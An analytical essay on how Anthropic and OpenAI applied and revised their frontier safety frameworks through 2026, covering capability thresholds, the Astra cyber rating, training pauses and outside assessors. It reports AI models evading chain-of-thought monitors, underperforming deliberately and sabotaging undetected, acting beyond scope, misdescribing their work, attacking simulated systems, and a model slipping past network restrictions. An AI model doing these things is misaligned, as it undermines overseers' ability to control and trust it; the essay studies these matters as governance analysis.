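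Staff opinion became much more important with Opus 4.5, in November 2025. The model had "roughly reached" the scores below which the company could simply have ruled out AI R&D-4, so it surveyed 18 employees who were among the model's heaviest users in Anthropic's coding tool. None of them believed that the model could fully automate an entry-level research or engineering role. Anthropic argued that it would struggle to stay on course for weeks, to collaborate, and to use a junior researcher's broad judgement. The company expected models to keep failing at long projects even as they solved every well-defined short task, so that short benchmarks would stop being informative.

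These employees knew the job better than any benchmark could represent it. But their 18 judgments were not independent, because they all used the same model with the same tools and could all have overlooked the same ability. They also worked for Anthropic, which wanted to release the model. Anthropic thought it plausible that, with better software around it, the model "may not be very far" from the threshold.

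Anthropic had an even narrower range of evidence for the next model, Opus 4.6, in February 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the model had saturated most of Anthropic's autonomy tests, meaning that its scores were too high to show anything further. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The company conceded in its log that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, thought that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3, but that its process was breaking down and wasn't on track to give reliable answers for Opus 5.

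Anthropic had already found a partial way around the problem. Although it had determined that Opus 4 was below the threshold, it wrote a trial version of the required safety argument for the model, and METR reviewed the argument (Anthropic, 2025). When it released Opus 4.5, the company promised such a report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable. This would let it comply with its policy without deciding borderline cases.

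This was the best of Anthropic's responses to an uninformative test. As with the decision to give Opus 4 heavy safeguards, the company did what the threshold would have required without waiting to learn whether the model had reached it. That works only while the requirement has been specified and is not too burdensome to meet. The difficult judgement then becomes whether the safety argument is convincing.

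### A threshold for the pace of progress

The 2026 versions of the policy replaced the question about entry-level researchers with a threshold that, according to Zinner, could be met in two ways. The first was a model that could do the work of all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second was AI progress, observed or expected, at twice its normal pace, with automated research plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the increase.

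Several releases were not hard tests of these conditions, because Anthropic could compare the new model with one it had already assessed. Anthropic's May *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the model didn't advance beyond the company's most capable one. Its July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 makes a similar comparison with Fable 5. This method saves work and is sound if the earlier assessment was right, but any mistake in that assessment carries over to every model cleared this way.

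For the strongest models, Anthropic had to answer the threshold question directly. It found that Mythos 5.1 was well below its human researchers and engineers, and that the model's effect on the pace of research was in line with existing trends. It found Opus 5.5 to be at or slightly above Mythos 5.1's level, but still far from replacing those staff. Anthropic's internal measures showed no "sustained AI-attributable 2× acceleration", and the results of outside testing were consistent with this.

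Applying a numerical threshold takes judgement, as a survey does. According to Zinner, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two in its public risk report of August, while METR calculated from the private version that the company's own figures implied 1.97. The gap between 1.97 and 2 is surely smaller than the measurement error. The company also had to choose a baseline for normal progress and estimate how much of the change came from AI rather than extra staff or computing power. METR said the threshold had plausibly been crossed by July, but most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

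In a wider assessment on 5 November, METR found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who replied that he agreed with many of the conclusions but that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. Anthropic had withheld much of the evidence from the public, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check.

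Four days later Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and reported that it didn't think the model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day, in a filing for investors, the company declared that it had met the threshold, based on expected future models. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the first is about a single model and the second is about the company's rate of progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, accepts Anthropic's finding on CB-2 for the new model but accuses the company of misleading readers about AI research.

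There is a good argument for counting expectations, because benchmarks record the results of research that has already happened. A company that waits for them to show a doubling will learn of it too late. Anthropic admitted in a filing on 2 November that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only afterwards. But Anthropic hasn't said publicly which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when, so outsiders can't check its forecast, and the company's private judgement decided this case too.

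For this threshold, the policy sets roadmap goals rather than fixed safeguards. The goals include keeping central records of important development work and using AI to search those records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems. Anthropic told investors that it was still "evaluating the implications".

Anthropic went much further on 30 November, when its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had postponed the first stage of training its next frontier model by at least six weeks and was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety work (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic had raised the standards it wanted to meet before training began. The company had clarified in April that it could pause development even when its policy didn't require it, and the delay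 looks like a use of that discretion.

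## How OpenAI decided on Astra while testing continued

OpenAI has also restricted models because of risks it could not rule out. In July 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as High in biology and chemistry, though it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice make a weapon. In February 2026, as a precaution, it also treated GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI: Planning as Though New AI Models Can Pose ‘High’ Risk* (2025) had reported two months earlier that the company was already planning as if new models could reach that level.

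Both decisions resembled Anthropic's decision on Opus 4. OpenAI had a standard for safeguards at the High capability level, so it could apply them without settling whether the model needed them. It had no such standard for the Critical level, and version 2 of its Preparedness Framework required it to halt development there until it had specified one. OpenAI reached that point with Astra in August 2026.

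### 7 August: Critical not ruled out

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity, in many well-defended critical systems, without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

In the first days of August, internal evaluations showed large gains in Astra's programming and cyber abilities. Based on these results and expert assessments, OpenAI concluded on the evening of 6 August that it could not rule out Critical. It announced this the next day, while testing continued, and published no scores.

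OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra by isolating test environments, reducing access to networks and tools, and strengthening protection of the weights. It paused internal work that didn't yet meet these controls and let the rest continue. It also began monitoring every use of Astra as an agent, including in training, and planned tests by government agencies and outside safety organisations. A White House official said that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration it would delay the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

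The framework gave only partial guidance. It lets the Safety Advisory Group ask for more research before ruling on a threshold, but it doesn't specify what happens to the model in the meantime. It also requires extra safeguards during development for any model "forecasted to reach" Critical. This requirement supported the stricter controls but didn't settle which work had to stop.

If OpenAI had treated Astra as Critical, as it had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High, the instruction to halt would have applied in full. OpenAI was therefore less cautious at the more dangerous threshold, as Anthropic was with Opus 4.5. A partial pause was still defensible because it was easy to reverse, and a full halt would have achieved little if Astra had turned out to be below the threshold. But the partial pause relied on new controls holding against a model that might be better at breaking them than any earlier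 model.

### 18 August: what stopped and what continued

Eleven days later, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may" meet the threshold. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes several pauses. For two weeks, the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, on the latest models it intended to deploy. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it used smaller runs to test the safeguards. Many Astra workloads also remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research. Some Astra training and testing already met the new requirements and continued.

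It is hard to tell how much of this the threshold caused. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that OpenAI had determined Astra was Critical, and that its framework had committed it to pausing at that point. But in its own post, OpenAI didn't yet claim that Astra had crossed the threshold, and it gave the July attack on Hugging Face as a second reason for slowing down. It told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but two weeks later it said the training pause had followed that incident and was a chance to harden its training systems. The pause shows that OpenAI will stop some work even to its own disadvantage, but it is weak evidence that a capability threshold alone would make it do so.

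The pause on individual workloads had no fixed end. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* quotes Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, as saying that staff would be unable to proceed for "as long as it takes" to meet the requirements. This gave researchers who wanted to resume a reason to build the missing protection, which a fixed pause would not have given them. However, OpenAI both wrote the requirements and judged whether each workload met them.

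### 1 September: the threshold met

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold. Astra had got a perfect score on a benchmark for exploiting known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, the company's previous leading model, and discovered two unknown flaws while taking it. In sessions led by experts, Astra also found new flaws in a browser and an operating system, both well defended, and turned them into working attacks.

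These examples don't clearly meet the framework's wording, which requires success in "many" critical systems and at all levels of severity, because they cover only a few systems. But under the framework, the advisory group should also judge all the evidence as a whole, and OpenAI treats any test result as a lower bound. Waiting for success against a long list of systems would have meant treating a very capable attacker as a doubtful case for weeks longer. OpenAI was probably right not to wait, though another company with the same results could have kept testing and honestly said that it had not yet confirmed the threshold.

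After OpenAI reached this conclusion, further tests of Astra's abilities could do little to help it decide whether to release the model. In the release case, a company that knows its model is above the threshold should withhold it, because releasing it with heavy safeguards loses five units. OpenAI instead judged that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" and that it could release the model. In terms of the release case, OpenAI thought that releasing a dangerous model with heavy safeguards had a positive payoff.

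A small improvement in the safeguards can turn that payoff positive. Suppose a dangerous model gives legitimate users the same benefits as a harmless one. With basic safeguards, the payoff of −200 is then 10 units of benefit minus 210 of harm. With heavy safeguards, the payoff of −5 is 7 units of benefit minus 12 of harm, so these safeguards prevent about 94% of the harm. If they prevented 97%, the harm would be less than the 7 units of benefit, and the company should release the model. A developer in this position needs to know quite precisely how well its safeguards work.

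OpenAI's published evidence was less precise than that. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a test that tried to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, while Sol refused 59%. Filters and account monitoring would stop some of the rest, but the refusal rate alone doesn't show how many attackers would eventually succeed or how much damage they would do.

OpenAI also tested whether Astra would cause harm without a malicious user. It gave models very hard or impossible cyber tasks in a simulation, where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried this in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is a large improvement, but the announcement omits the number of tests, and a clean record is weaker evidence when there are fewer of them. A model that cheated 3% of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of never cheating in 100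 tests.

The framework required safeguards against Critical risks during development as well as before release, but it had no standard for judging them. OpenAI had also promised to update the framework before any model reached Critical, and on 18 August it was still planning to do so. The September announcement partly supplied a standard. It required protection against people who would use Astra for attacks and against unauthorised actions by the model itself, along with rapid detection and containment of such actions. But it didn't specify how often the safeguards may fail, so an outsider couldn't use it to check OpenAI's verdict.

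OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August, four days before it announced that Astra was Critical, on the grounds that new safety and security requirements were in place. The framework didn't say what a Critical standard had to contain, so it is unclear whether those requirements met one. If they did, OpenAI had met the condition for resuming development; if not, it should have halted Astra's development on 1 September.

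### 3 September: a restricted release

Two days later OpenAI began releasing the model as GPT-6 Astra. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber abilities. OpenAI planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for people who defend computer systems. It accepted that its protections would delay some legitimate work. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* notes that this included work by agencies and businesses to repair flaws before attackers used them. The monitors could also stop long tasks unrelated to security.

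One finding published that day counted against the safeguards. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while working, was harder to monitor than Sol's. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage tasks undetected.

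OpenAI replied that these results came mostly from tests in which it had told the model to evade monitoring, and that Astra otherwise respected restrictions better than Sol. OpenAI regards alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an extra layer. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But some of that difference could be because monitors missed more of Astra's misbehaviour, since a model that reveals less in its reasoning may receive fewer flags.

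Here the framework did require that if testers find a High or Critical model can undermine its safeguards, the argument for those safeguards must hold up despite that ability. OpenAI could meet this condition by relying on protections other than the chain of thought, such as limits on what the model can access. Its overview acknowledges that alignment checks need to go beyond reading the model's reasoning, but it doesn't show in detail how the existing protections would work against a model that tried to evade them.

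Independent tests were also less favourable than OpenAI's own. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the UK AI Security Institute found Astra more likely than Sol to carry out simulated attacks that nobody had authorised. The institute stressed that its tests did not attack real systems. Still, the finding makes it harder to rely on a simulation in which Astra never misbehaved, especially one that OpenAI had modelled on an incident it already knew about.

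### GPT-6.1 Astra and an unpublished bar

On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its scope and authorisation, or on how it told users about its work (CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). In tests, it sometimes continued a task without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and described its actions inaccurately.

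Jain described a trade-off in reducing what OpenAI calls laziness, a model's tendency to give up on difficult tasks. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models. Training a model to push through obstacles may also make it more willing to push through limits its user has set, although OpenAI had not yet established the cause. The company planned to investigate, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*.

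No published criterion seems to have set this bar. The Preparedness Framework concerns severe harm, such as thousands of deaths, and a model can mislead its users about a programming task without causing harm on that scale. The framework lists following instructions as one possible argument that a misaligned model won't cause severe harm, but a developer may rely instead on human and AI oversight, or on restricting what the model can access. A model that exceeded its instructions could therefore still pass if the other protections were good enough. The framework suggests testing whether the model "consistently" acts on its user's instructions in realistic settings, but it doesn't set a required rate.

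OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the companion document for its legal duties, comes somewhat closer because it covers risks from models that circumvent oversight. But those are also catastrophic or systemic risks, and Jain's statement cites neither document. In August OpenAI had announced that it would require stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training, but it did not publish how strong that evidence had to be.

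OpenAI may have had an unwritten rule that a new model must not behave worse than the last one. It compared Astra with Sol throughout its September announcements, and GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor on scope and honesty. Such a rule would be easy to apply, because testers can run both models on the same tasks, but a badly behaved model would set a low standard for the next one. The rule would also need a way to weigh one kind of behaviour against another, since GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness.

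The capability threshold settled little in these two decisions. OpenAI released a model that it had placed at its highest level of cyber danger, and withheld a later version because of how it behaved. Someone who had only the framework and the two models' capability scores could not have predicted these decisions. The second may well have been right, and the company gave up a planned launch for it. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short, or whether OpenAI would treat the next model the same way when a competitor was about to release its own.

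### Reviews before each stage

Version 2 of the framework focuses on deployment and generally requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. The safety reviews that OpenAI described in November begin earlier, before employees use a model for their work. At each stage, reviewers ask whether the combined protections are enough for what the model can do and what it can access.

The protections change from one stage to the next. During research, OpenAI doesn't yet know whether it can trust a model's alignment, so it relies heavily on containment and trains frontier models without live internet access. It tests the barriers by having teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. Once employees start using a model, they can give it access to the wider internet, internal messages and code, as ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), a Chinese news report on the policy,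 explains. OpenAI then depends more on alignment and on monitors that watch for data theft and attempts to bypass restrictions.

These reviews suit a decision that must be made while evidence is still arriving. Testers can keep gathering evidence about a model in a sealed environment before anyone gives it access to important systems, and approving the model at one review doesn't commit the company to approving it at the next. But the policy describes what reviewers consider, not what result a model needs to pass. It also says only that the Safety Advisory Group and a board committee "may" review or oversee the conclusions.

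OpenAI wants safety cases to support these decisions. Its paper *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its early guidelines cover technical safeguards, operating practices and incident investigations. This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI developers usually begin the safety argument after the model exists. However, OpenAI treats full safety cases as an aspiration and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power.

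An incident on 20 September showed why such a case should cover operating practices. A research model in training got past OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system alerted the company after 15 minutes, according to Mint, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours. Under a rule OpenAI set in August for its highest-priority alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. If this alert was in that category, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

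OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days afterwards. It has since built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. This removes one source of delay, but someone still has to decide to give the instruction. The 30-minute rule is among the easiest to act on that OpenAI has published, because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the model is dangerous. Its value depends on whether staff follow it when stopping a run is expensive.

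### Deciding on its own evidence

OpenAI ran most of the tests behind these decisions, wrote the standards and judged the results. Under its framework, company leaders appoint the Safety Advisory Group's members and can make decisions without the group, although the board may reverse those decisions. OpenAI also planned for government agencies and outside safety organisations to test Astra, but it would decide how much weight to give their findings.

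Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, which will place staff inside the company. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers, METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models during training.

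Critics think this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. The limits on talking to employees concern her because employees help outsiders find out what they have missed. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can also ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

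In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz describes mixed terms for publishing. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. Readers should therefore be able to tell where evidence is missing. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors and thinks the programme could still grow into what Altman pledged.

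California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control" and a culture that puts growth ahead of safety. No court has tested these claims yet. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory safety rules based on capabilities, and in September it backed two California bills that would support independent safety assessments and set standards for AI auditors.

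The new assessments came too late to inform the release of Astra. They could make later decisions easier to check, particularly if assessors see the results a model needed for release as well as those it achieved. If they see only the test results, they can confirm that a model such as GPT-6.1 Astra misreported its work in a certain share of tasks, but they can't tell whether that share was too high by OpenAI's own standard.

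## Changing the criteria as evidence arrives

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe their safety frameworks as living documents and can rewrite them at any time. If the managers in the release case rewrote a criterion whenever it would block a launch, it would never prevent one. But if they could never rewrite it, they would have to keep following a criterion based on what they believed when they knew least about their models.

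### The case for commitment

In *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott argued that even a well-meaning government that understands the situation can do worse by choosing the best policy at each moment than by keeping to a rule. One of their examples is a flood plain where nobody ought to build. The government announces that it won't pay for flood defences there. But people know that once houses stand on the plain, protecting them will be the best policy, so they build anyway and the government has to pay.

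The release case can produce the same problem. Suppose the probability of danger is 3%, and engineers must start work on heavy safeguards months before the model is ready. The company announces that it will withhold the model if they haven't finished. Releasing with heavy safeguards would be worth 6.6 units, releasing with basic ones 3.7, and withholding nothing. If the heavy safeguards aren't ready, the company would therefore do better to release the model anyway, with basic ones. Engineers who foresee this may give the work a low priority, and the company then gets 3.7 units. If they had believed the announcement, the company could have had 6.6, minus the cost of building the safeguards.

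Anthropic hoped its policy would work as an "internal forcing function" of this kind by making safeguards a requirement for launching a model. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop better filters for chemical and biological weapons.

The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that a rational agent can simply carry out such a plan. He called this resolute choice and contrasted it with sophisticated choice, in which people predict what they will later want and adopt only plans they expect to follow. A sophisticated company would foresee that it would give way, so it would either not make the announcement or have someone else enforce it. A resolute company would make the announcement and, if necessary, withhold the model, even though releasing it would then be worth 3.7 units more. McClennen thought resolute agents do better by their own standards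 because they can benefit from plans that others can't carry out.

Withholding a model on launch day can't change whether the engineers finished their work. This is less of a problem for a company that will soon launch another model, because its engineers will remember whether it withheld this one.

Joseph Raz's *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) helps explain what it means to be bound by a commitment. Ordinary reasons count for or against an act. Raz also described exclusionary reasons, which are reasons not to act on certain other reasons. In one example, Ann has until midnight to decide whether to make a complicated investment. She is too tired to trust her judgement, so she declines the offer without weighing its merits. Managers under pressure before a launch have a similar reason to distrust their judgement about whether a criterion still makes sense.

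Exclusionary reasons can be narrow. A company could commit itself to ignoring its revenue and its rivals' launch dates while remaining free to respond to new evidence about what its models can do. Whether a revision to its release criteria broke that commitment would then depend on the company's reason for making it.

### The case for revision

In 1956 the philosopher J. J. C. Smart called it "rule worship" to keep to a generally useful rule when one knows that breaking it would do more good. His objection is especially strong when the people who wrote the rule knew very little. When Anthropic wrote its first policy in 2023, language models were essentially chat interfaces. They can now browse the web, run code and carry out long tasks, so a policy that never changed would not cover many of the ways they could do harm.

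New evidence can also show that a criterion is too strict or too lenient. In the release case, how confident the company must be before it relies on basic safeguards depends on how much damage a dangerous model would do. If the company learns that its estimate of the damage was wrong, it should change the level of confidence it requires.

Even sensible revisions can look self-serving. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the extra time had produced better tests, and extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The change may well have been right, but it relaxed a rule that the company had just broken.

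Kydland and Prescott's argument allows rules that respond to evidence. A rule can specify in advance what to do after each possible test result, and a developer who follows it is keeping a commitment. Keeping the commitment conflicts with responding to evidence when the rule's writers didn't foresee that evidence. For economic policy, Kydland and Prescott suggested making rules slow to change except in emergencies, for example by letting new ones take effect only after two years. Policymakers would then gain little from changing a rule to suit an immediate problem.

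### How to tell learning from evasion

Outsiders can't know a company's motives for revising its release criteria, but they can first ask whether it said in advance what evidence would justify the change. A company that announces "we will raise this threshold if a trial with 500 novices shows no benefit" can't later pick whichever study suits it.

It also matters whether the company made the change before it knew how the old rule would apply to a model it wanted to release. There may be good reasons for a change made before then, but one made afterwards invites suspicion, as it would if an examiner lowered the pass mark after seeing a particular student's paper.

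Finally, outsiders can ask whether the same review could have tightened the rule. The principle of reflection says that people's present beliefs should match the average of what they expect to believe later. So if managers can predict that every review will lead to a looser rule, they already think the present rule is too strict and aren't waiting for evidence. A run of small relaxations isn't proof of this, since honest reviews might loosen a rule slightly nine times and tighten it sharply the tenth, but there should be some result that would have led the managers to tighten it.

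A revision can fail all these tests and still be right, because a company can't plan for evidence it doesn't foresee. The company should then have to explain the revision more fully than one it had planned.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy committed the company to withdrawing a model if it needed ASL-3 safeguards that Anthropic couldn't provide and temporary measures weren't enough. Anthropic would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until its security met the standard.

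In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause if safeguards were inadequate from version 3.0 of its policy. Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. The plans appear in a public roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals, and the company promises to grade its progress publicly. It must also publish regular risk reports that address any gap between its protections and those it recommends for the whole industry.

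Two of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy were the "zone of ambiguity" in its test results and its doubt that it could meet the higher safety levels alone. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that politicians had turned their attention to competitiveness and growth. Under the old policy, it might have had to stop indefinitely while its rivals continued, and the world might have been no safer.

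One objection is that a commitment to pause matters most when a developer has the most to lose by pausing. An exception for close competition makes the commitment much weaker, because the leading developers are usually close. By changing the old commitment, Anthropic also gave up a possible way to put pressure on governments, which it had never used. A leading company's refusal to continue would have been hard for them to ignore.

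The change does rather poorly on the tests. Anthropic had not named ambiguous evaluations or an unhelpful government as grounds for dropping the commitment. A footnote in version 2.2 did allow it to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the overall risk and pressed the American government to act. But Anthropic's announcement didn't justify the change by pointing to a rival's dangerous model.

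The timing is harder to judge. Anthropic revised the policy before it had found that any model needed the undefined ASL-4 safeguards, and presented this as a reason to act early. But it had already found it difficult to rule out that Opus 4.5 had reached the relevant weapons threshold, so it could see that the old rule might soon apply.

The new reporting duties were stricter than the old ones, but the reasons for dropping the pause could hardly have supported a stricter pause. If the government had been more helpful, Anthropic might have kept its commitment unchanged. So the company mostly learned that the commitment would be harder to keep than it had hoped, and learned much less about whether a pause would be needed. Because it was open about this, "evasion" is too harsh a word.

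Anthropic has since shown that it will delay work even without a binding rule. It clarified in Version 3.1 that it could still pause when it thought this appropriate, and in November it postponed training its next frontier model. But a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes, so staff and rivals can't plan around it as they could around a commitment they believed.

Smaller edits can be as important as a rewrite. In May 2025, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard days before first applying it. That change fails the tests more clearly than the dropped pause does, because Anthropic loosened a requirement just before it had to meet it and had named no evidence that would justify doing so.

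On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". Two weeks later, in *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), it judged that Mythos 5 hadn't crossed the threshold. The new wording may well be better, but Anthropic was probably already testing Mythos 5 when it made the change, so it should publish whether Mythos 5 would have crossed the old threshold.

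Other edits have instead made the rules stricter. In 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body independent of its shareholders, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that lets it adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

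OpenAI's reason is that a rival's release can limit how much its own safeguards achieve. In the release case, a dangerous model with basic safeguards does 210 units of harm. Suppose a rival has already released a similar model that most attackers would use instead, so the company's model would add only 20 units. At a 10% probability of danger, releasing with basic safeguards is then worth 8.0 units and releasing with heavy ones about 6.9. A company that counted only the harm it added would therefore remove its heavy safeguards.

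This calculation assumes the rival's release can't be reversed. If a regulator might still make the rival withdraw its model or improve its filters, a second unprotected model would make the regulator's task harder and do more harm than the figures suggest. OpenAI's requirement to keep stronger safeguards than the other developer prevents two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other, but it lets the least careful company influence how careful OpenAI has to be.

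*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review from 2025, gives the clause qualified support. The reviewer doesn't trust OpenAI to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's, but thinks a promise to announce the change and share evidence is better than none. The clause might also make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards are inadequate. The reviewer's larger complaint is that the framework is too vague to constrain the company much even without the clause, because it requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" risk without specifying how sure OpenAI must be that they do.

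The clause does well on the first test, since OpenAI named the trigger before any rival had set it off. But OpenAI would decide later whether to use the clause, probably when it had a model of its own waiting for release. The clause could also only lower OpenAI's standard, since nothing in it would raise the standard if a rival showed that stronger safeguards were practical.

OpenAI may not need the clause to lower its standard. The framework also lists the "baseline risk from other deployments" among the things its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release could therefore lower the standard through an ordinary judgement, apparently without a public announcement. Vague criteria make this kind of unrecorded revision easy, because a company can reinterpret them without changing the text.

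The 2025 rewrite also weakened a promise in the 2023 version of the framework that independent third parties would audit OpenAI's evaluations. The reviewer says that OpenAI ignored this commitment. Version 2 provides for outside evaluation only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it, which the reviewer calls weaker but more honest. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI described the rewrite as a way to make its requirements clearer and its testing fast enough for more frequent releases. Those are reasons to change how it tests models, but they don't explain why it should need less outside checking.

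### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it was revising the framework again because its models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. The framework mostly dates back to 2023. Earlier in August, OpenAI had described it as a guide for identifying progress and planning a response.

OpenAI had expected to make this update before any of its models reached Critical, but hadn't published it when it gave Astra that rating on 1 September. On 5 November it gave the same rating to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws, and released it to a small group of vetted customers. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI said its researchers had used the model to find 81 serious, previously unknown flaws in Firefox.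 By late November the company was still using the High and Critical levels, and it doesn't appear to have published a new version of the framework.

OpenAI had named the trigger in advance, but it has missed its deadline. It is now writing the standard for Critical safeguards after releasing models that the standard would cover, which makes it tempting to define "sufficient" as whatever safeguards those models already had. OpenAI could reduce suspicion that it has done this by specifying how often safeguards may fail and reporting whether each earlier release would have passed.

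The direction of change is more encouraging, since OpenAI tightened its practices in August before it had rewritten the framework. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that expanded monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also accepted substantial costs and delays to move research to more secure systems. These changes show that evidence can lead OpenAI to tighten its rules, but OpenAI could relax them just as quickly while they remain outside the framework.

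### Limits that rivals would share

Anthropic gave up its commitment mainly because it might have to stop alone. A limit that bound every leading developer would remove much of that problem. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed one in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Developers would agree on a first limit and on a concrete milestone in monitoring or understanding AI that they must reach before exceeding that limit. His example of a milestone is a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's chain of thought.

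Pachocki wants to base the limit on perplexity and other measurements. A language model predicts a text one token (a short piece of text) at a time, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If a text has N tokens, its log-perplexity is:

−(1/N) × Σ ln P(actual token | the tokens before it)

OpenAI's main test uses the company's own code, and lower scores mean better predictions. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, the three models gave the correct token a typical probability of 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at scores between 0.70 and 0.68, or a probability of about 50%, but doesn't know what they will be.

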